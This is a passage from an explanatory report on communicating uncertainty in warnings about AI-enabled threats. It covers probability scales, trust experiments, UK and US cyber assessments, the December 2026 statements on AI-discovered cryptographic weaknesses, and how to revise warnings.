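| Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% | Very likely: over 90% |
| Likely: 55–80% | Likely: 55–75% | Likely: over 66% |
| Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40% to just under 50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
| Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% | Unlikely: under 33% |
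| Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% | Very unlikely: under 10% |
| Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: up to 5% | Exceptionally unlikely: under 1% |

The scales that match words to probabilities differ. An 85% chance is "very likely" to an American analyst but "likely" to a climate scientist. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* reports that NATO uses "highly likely" for chances above 90%. Britain, a NATO member, uses it for chances of 80–90%.

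Words such as "remote" are also least useful for rare disasters. In Britain, "remote" covers every chance from one in a million to one in twenty, so it would hide most of the disagreement among the forecasters in the novice biology trial about the risk of a catastrophic outbreak. If a precaution is worth taking only when the risk is above 2%, readers can't tell from "remote" whether to take it. The British guidance recommends words because a figure like 55% looks more precise than most intelligence is. That is a fair reason to avoid single figures, but a range such as "1–3%" also avoids this problem.

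Most readers have never seen these scales. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues showed eight sentences from IPCC reports to almost 11,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages, and asked what probability each sentence conveyed. In every sample, people took the terms to be closer to 50% than the IPCC meant. The public's average reading of "very unlikely" was 41%, according to Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014). A warning that uses the terms correctly can therefore lead readers to overestimate the chance of a rare harm and underestimate the chance of a near-certain one.

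Printing numbers beside probability words helps readers interpret them as intended. Some participants in the study saw the numbers in the sentence itself, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". This raised the share of estimates within the IPCC's ranges from about 27% to 40% overall, and from 19% to 37% for "very likely". Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, also blames the IPCC's definitions. A scale based on people's ordinary usage would have matched about 40% of estimates in the Australian and British samples, compared with 26% for the IPCC's scale.

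Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested the American scale on 924 people. When the official range appeared in brackets after a term, the ranges readers gave for that term overlapped with it by 66% on average, compared with 32% when they saw only the words. A link to the full table or a pop-up box helped much less. In one earlier study, people opened the linked table only about one time in eight, so a glossary at the back of a warning is of little use.

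Experts also misread words like "likely". Of the 19 professional avalanche forecasters in *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and one took it to mean that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. They may have chosen such low numbers because even a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche is frighteningly high. A warning that a catastrophic cyberattack is "likely" can be misread in the same way.

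Two phrases can also convey the same probability but affect people differently. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, found that people took both "unlikely" and "a small possibility" to mean a probability of around 20%. But in an experiment with 481 British residents, 48% thought a scientist who called an outcome "unlikely" was disagreeing with other scientists, against 22% for "a small possibility". "Unlikely" also led people to think of reasons why the event wouldn't happen. In an earlier computer game, players were less willing to evacuate when a landslide was "unlikely" than when it had "a small probability". "A small chance, about 5%" is therefore probably better wording for a rare danger that people should prepare for, although in another of the climate experiments the choice of phrase didn't affect how concerned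 people felt.

### Admitting doubt without losing trust

Officials often leave out their doubts because they expect to lose trust by admitting them. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested that expectation in four online experiments with 4,249 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. Participants read a short text about a figure such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Some saw only the figure. Others also saw a range ("minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000") or a sentence saying that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower.

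Across the four experiments, the range lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations, while the vague sentence lowered it by 0.55. The range barely changed trust in the people who produced the figure (0.03), while the vague sentence lowered it by 0.21. People with strong views on immigration reacted to uncertainty about migration figures much as everyone else did. In a test on the BBC News website, 1,531 readers saw one of three versions of a real article about unemployment. Those who saw a range noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians no less.

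A range conveys uncertainty better than a single hedging word. Adding "estimated" to a figure didn't reduce trust, but it didn't make people think the figure was uncertain either. Readers may notice that a range exists without taking in how wide it is. When van der Bles and colleagues doubled the width of a range, people didn't see the figure as any less certain. A company that puts a risk at "0.1% to 10%" should therefore also say plainly that it hardly knows how large the risk is.

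These figures all described the present, but a warning is about the future. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to that case. Among 10,519 people in 12 countries, a range around a COVID-19 figure slightly reduced trust in the number and had no effect on trust in its source. In a second experiment with 2,309 Britons, the effect was similarly small for projections of future deaths. Kerr and colleagues also cite a contrary study, in which people who saw a range for future deaths trusted scientists less than those who saw one number. In older studies reviewed in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, 25–49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, and 8–20% took them as the opposite.

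On balance, giving a range seems to reduce trust in a source very little. No one appears to have tested this with a warning about AI misuse, where the range would come from someone's judgement instead of a survey. But players in the road-salting experiment made better decisions when they saw a probability, which is another reason to state one.

### How official AI assessments express confidence

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) uses the Yardstick when it writes about AI. Its May 2025 report, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, printed the scale before its main judgements. The NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly" make parts of hacking more effective. It saw a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable by 2027, assuming that defences lagged or stayed the same. It thought fully automated advanced attacks were "unlikely" by then.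 That means 25–35% on the Yardstick, so such an attack in 2027 would not by itself show that the judgement was wrong.

The assessment also usefully acknowledged that "technical surprise is likely". But it used "almost certain" or "almost certainly" more than a dozen times, sometimes for statements that could hardly be false, such as that insufficient security would give attackers more opportunity. The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025), which apply across British intelligence assessment, call for testable judgements that contain a hypothesis, a probability term and a timeframe.

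The NCSC's annual review of November 2026 came closer to that. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reported that the agency judged it "highly likely" (80–90%) that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028. One version of her article's headline changed this to "likely" (55–75% on the Yardstick), and another gave no probability. Even the original wording is ambiguous, because "by 2028" could mean the start or the end of that year, and investigators may disagree about what counts as AI-powered.

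The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes in ordinary prose how strong the evidence is and where researchers disagree. That suits a review of hundreds of studies, but nobody will be able to score its accuracy later.

A statement of how likely an event is, whether in ordinary prose or on a likelihood scale, doesn't show how good the evidence is. The 50% chance that a fair coin lands heads is well established, but a 50% chance that criminals will use AI against hospitals next year might be a guess that a single new case would move to 80%. British analysts are therefore supposed to add a rating of high, moderate or low confidence and give the reason for it. American analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. The NCSC's 2025 assessment gave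 likelihoods but no confidence ratings.

### What a warning should contain

Public-health agencies have long experience warning people before the facts are clear. The CDC's manual on crisis and emergency risk communication has six principles: be first, be right, be credible, express empathy, promote action and show respect. Being right includes saying what officials don't yet know and how they are trying to find out. In 2017 the World Health Organization (WHO) likewise advised authorities to state openly what they know and don't know at the time, and to recommend specific actions people can realistically take.

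Much of this advice comes from surveys, reviews of past epidemics, and interviews with people who lived through them. Researchers can't rerun an epidemic with a different announcement, so experiments test one element of a warning at a time, usually online and with people who are in no danger. "Be first" is the hardest principle to test, and it often conflicts with "be right" because the earliest warnings rest on the least evidence.

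A warning should explain what the source knows and how. ODNI's rules require analysts to separate information from assumptions and to explain what would follow if an important assumption proved wrong. A warning about AI misuse should at least make clear whether it relies on a laboratory test, a batch of banned accounts or complaints from victims, since these support different claims. The evidence for such openness is fairly good. The experiments with ranges found little loss of trust, and in the vaccine experiment openness increased trust, though it also reduced the number of people who wanted the vaccine.

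A warning should include what AI adds to the threat, because that affects which remedy people choose, though no experiment supports this directly. In 2025 the NCSC wrote that AI would mostly improve existing techniques and would help novices "from a low base". People who read that would be less likely to abandon ordinary precautions than people who read the withdrawn claim that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks.

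A warning's instructions need the most care. The health experiments suggest that a threat persuades people more when it comes with a statement about efficacy, so a warning should tell each audience what to do and why it works. "Organisations should strengthen their defences" doesn't tell a shopkeeper what to do. If the public can do nothing useful, the source should say so and say who is dealing with the problem.

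ODNI also asks intelligence analysts to identify, where appropriate, "indicators" that would alter a judgement if detected. An agency that expects AI to speed up attacks could announce that it will lower its estimate if the typical gap between a flaw's publication and its first use in an attack stays above 80 days for another year. Naming indicators makes it harder for the source to explain away whatever happens, but whether it makes the public trust a warning more is unknown.

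A review date serves much the same purpose. After 2011, American terrorism alerts had to carry an expiry date, which at least stopped them from becoming permanent. A date also makes it easier to warn early, because people can see that the source expects to know more by then. This advice, too, rests on experience and common sense.

### Detail that helps both checkers and attackers

The more a warning explains, the more it may help someone who wants to do harm. In 2011 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the attention hazard, in which drawing attention to an idea increases risk even if the idea is already public. An attacker has thousands of possible methods and limited time. A government that announces which method it fears helps narrow the choice, and a company that adds "our model found it in a week" tells the attacker that the search is worth starting.

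But outsiders need some detail to check a claim, and the amount varies. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and a new way to attack a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the HAWK attack was easy to check because it ran in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code could see whether it recovered the keys. The AES result was a subtler speed-up. A machine-checked proof can help verify that kind of result, but human experts still have to check that the theorem matches the claim.

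Anthropic could publish those results because they affected no system in use. When people already depend on a vulnerable system, a source can give the details to an independent body in confidence and let that body announce whether the claim holds. The public then learns that a competent outsider has checked the claim, while little new information reaches attackers.

The value of outside confirmation depends on how the outsider reached its view. The warning from the invented company that gains from alarm raised a listener's belief in the danger from 10% to only 14%. Suppose an independent body then confirms the claim, and would do so 90% of the time if the danger were real and 5% of the time if it weren't. Her belief should rise to 75%. If the body would have repeated the company's claim either way, her belief should stay at 14%. A confirmation is therefore more useful if the body explains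 what it examined, even if it can't reveal what it found.

### The cryptography statement of December 2026

The warnings about encryption in the first week of December 2026 tested all of this. On 30 November, Anthropic published research on a theoretical quantum attack on some of the newer, quantum-resistant encryption. On 2 December, the NSA and two other US offices announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in cryptography in current use, without saying which companies or what kind. Many people couldn't tell whether the announcement referred to Anthropic's research.

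The official messages also seemed to conflict. The three offices saw no "immediate and widespread threat", while a notice from the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The statements are compatible, because a danger can be serious for a few networks without being widespread. But the offices' wording also allows for an immediate threat to a few networks, so it offers little reassurance to anyone whose network might be among them.

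Britain helped on 3 December, when Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists that the discovery was "new" and "valid", concerned algorithms in use, and was separate from Anthropic's published research (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He saw no immediate threat and didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. He declined to identify the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. The prime minister's office agreed with the American assessment and called the danger neither imminent nor pervasive (The News International, 2026, *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat*).

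This was a real gain, since people no longer had to rely only on unnamed companies and one American agency. But the NCSC was not a fully independent source. It had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse referred questions to the NSA about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret. He also did not explain publicly how the NCSC had established that the discovery was valid.

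In their joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that they had found the weaknesses separately, and that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They wrote that the weaknesses "aren't an immediate threat to the public", didn't affect the newer standards, and were unrelated to Anthropic's papers on lattices (the mathematics behind some of those standards). The companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

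The companies did not name an algorithm. They advised everyone to follow the NSA's steps. They were also moving their own systems to the new encryption by the first half of 2027 instead of several years later, starting with critical systems. They defended the research by saying that early discovery gives defenders time, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from finding the same things.

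The statement did some things well as a warning. It separated two stories that people had confused, and in it the companies said what they would do and by when. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took it as a strong sign that no cryptographic apocalypse was imminent, as the companies seem to have intended.

The statement had gaps that secrecy doesn't explain. "Immediate" could mean this month or this decade. It doesn't make clear how much of the work the models did, so readers can't judge what AI added. The NSA's steps were for people who run sensitive networks, and the companies gave households no advice. Whitehouse had advised them two days earlier, saying that people who use reputable services and install automatic updates will get the new protection without doing anything, and that they "should not worry about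 their bank account security". The companies also gave no date for an update. Without telling attackers anything, they could have promised to name the algorithms once most important systems had switched.

Different deadlines also made the message inconsistent. The companies and the NSA were in a hurry, but the NCSC kept its target of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems. Whitehouse said this was because some people had treated the existing deadlines as optional.

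The joint statement didn't indicate whether the weaknesses affected elliptic-curve mathematics, which the signatures that authorise bitcoin payments depend on, so investors had to guess at the part that mattered most to them. Bitcoin had already fallen sharply that week. After the statement it rose about 3%, from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, but lost the gain by mid-afternoon. Cryptocurrency prices move for many reasons, so a change of that size on one Saturday is weak evidence, but it is what one would expect if the reassurance left the main question open. The companies could have ruled out elliptic curves, if that was true, but each algorithm they cleared would have narrowed an attacker's search. Even the published assurance that the newer standards don't share the weaknesses narrowed it a little.

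### An exaggerated warning, rewritten

Suppose an agency that handles fraud complaints wants to warn small businesses about fake invoices. Both versions below are invented, including the figures.

| Exaggerated | Rewritten |
|---|---|
| "AI criminals are coming for every small business." | "A small business has about a 5% chance (range 2–10%) of getting a fake invoice written with AI in 2027." |
| "Nobody can spot these perfect emails." | "We base this on 412 reports from firms this year. Many firms never report, and we can't always tell whether AI wrote an email, so our confidence is low." |
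| "The world has never seen anything like it." | "Criminals sent fake invoices long before AI. It helps them write to more firms in better English, but they still need you to pay into a new account." |
| "Experts cannot rule out ruin for thousands." | "Most firms that get one don't pay. Those that paid typically lost $3,000 to $12,000." |
| "Stay vigilant." | "Before you pay into a new account, phone the supplier on a number you already have." |
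| "The threat grows every day." | "We will raise our estimate if reports double by June and lower it if they halve. We will publish new figures on 1 July 2027 either way." |

Most of the changes replace language that only sets a mood with information a reader can use or check. If the agency had 40,000 reports and losses that closed firms, the same method would produce a much more frightening warning, and the old "stay vigilant" would look like an understatement, so the agency hasn't simply toned the warning down. The new version also leaves out which phrases fooled the most people, because bookkeepers don't need them and they could help criminals.

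The new version is duller and much longer, and people may share it less, as the climate experiment suggests. Editors will also cut it, so the agency should write the short version itself: "About one small business in 20 may get a fake AI-written invoice next year. Phone the supplier before paying into a new account." That keeps the probability and the action together. The evidence, confidence rating and review date can go underneath for people who want to check them.

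### Withdrawing or revising a warning

If an agency gives a 5% chance that a fraud will spread and it doesn't, the agency has no error to correct. It should still tell people that the warning has ended and how things turned out, because otherwise they will decide for themselves whether it was a false alarm. American weather forecasters don't do this for tornado warnings.

If a warning rested on faulty evidence, its source should withdraw it through the same channels that carried the original, naming the fault and stating which parts still hold. MIT took its ransomware paper off its website, but that did little for people who had read the 80% figure in a newsletter. If the evidence was sound but has since changed, the source should give the new fact and its date. American health officials would probably have found it easier to update their advice on masks in 2020 if they had sounded less certain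 in February.

British and American intelligence rules both require analysts to say how a judgement differs from earlier ones. The NCSC's 2025 assessment built on its January 2024 assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat*, but did not list the judgements that had changed, so readers have to compare the two line by line. In November 2026 the agency published a further assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which covers the period to 2028. A short table of old and new judgements in each edition would take an hour to write and would let readers see how good the earlier ones were.

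The evidence that corrections protect trust is mixed. In *The Corrections Dilemma* (2023), Freitag, Gochee and colleagues found that when a news outlet corrected its own mistake, readers' beliefs became more accurate but their trust in the outlet fell. An agency that cares only about its short-term reputation therefore has a reason not to correct a mistaken warning. In *Disclose your flaws!* (2016), Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme compared readers' reactions when a science blogger admitted a mistake and when another scientist pointed it out. Readers thought the blogger less expert in both cases, but they rated her honesty and goodwill higher when she admitted the mistake herself.

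The two findings are consistent. People trust a source less after it admits a mistake than if nobody had noticed the mistake, but more than if somebody else had exposed it. Which comparison matters depends on the chance of exposure, which is high for prominent AI warnings because security researchers and rival companies are eager to find flaws in them. However, neither study concerned a danger to the public or followed people for long.

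A tentative first warning also makes a later correction less damaging, as the British vaccine announcement experiment suggests. An agency that gave a range and a review date can publish its correction as the update it promised. The correction then probably looks less like an admission of error, though nobody seems to have tested that.
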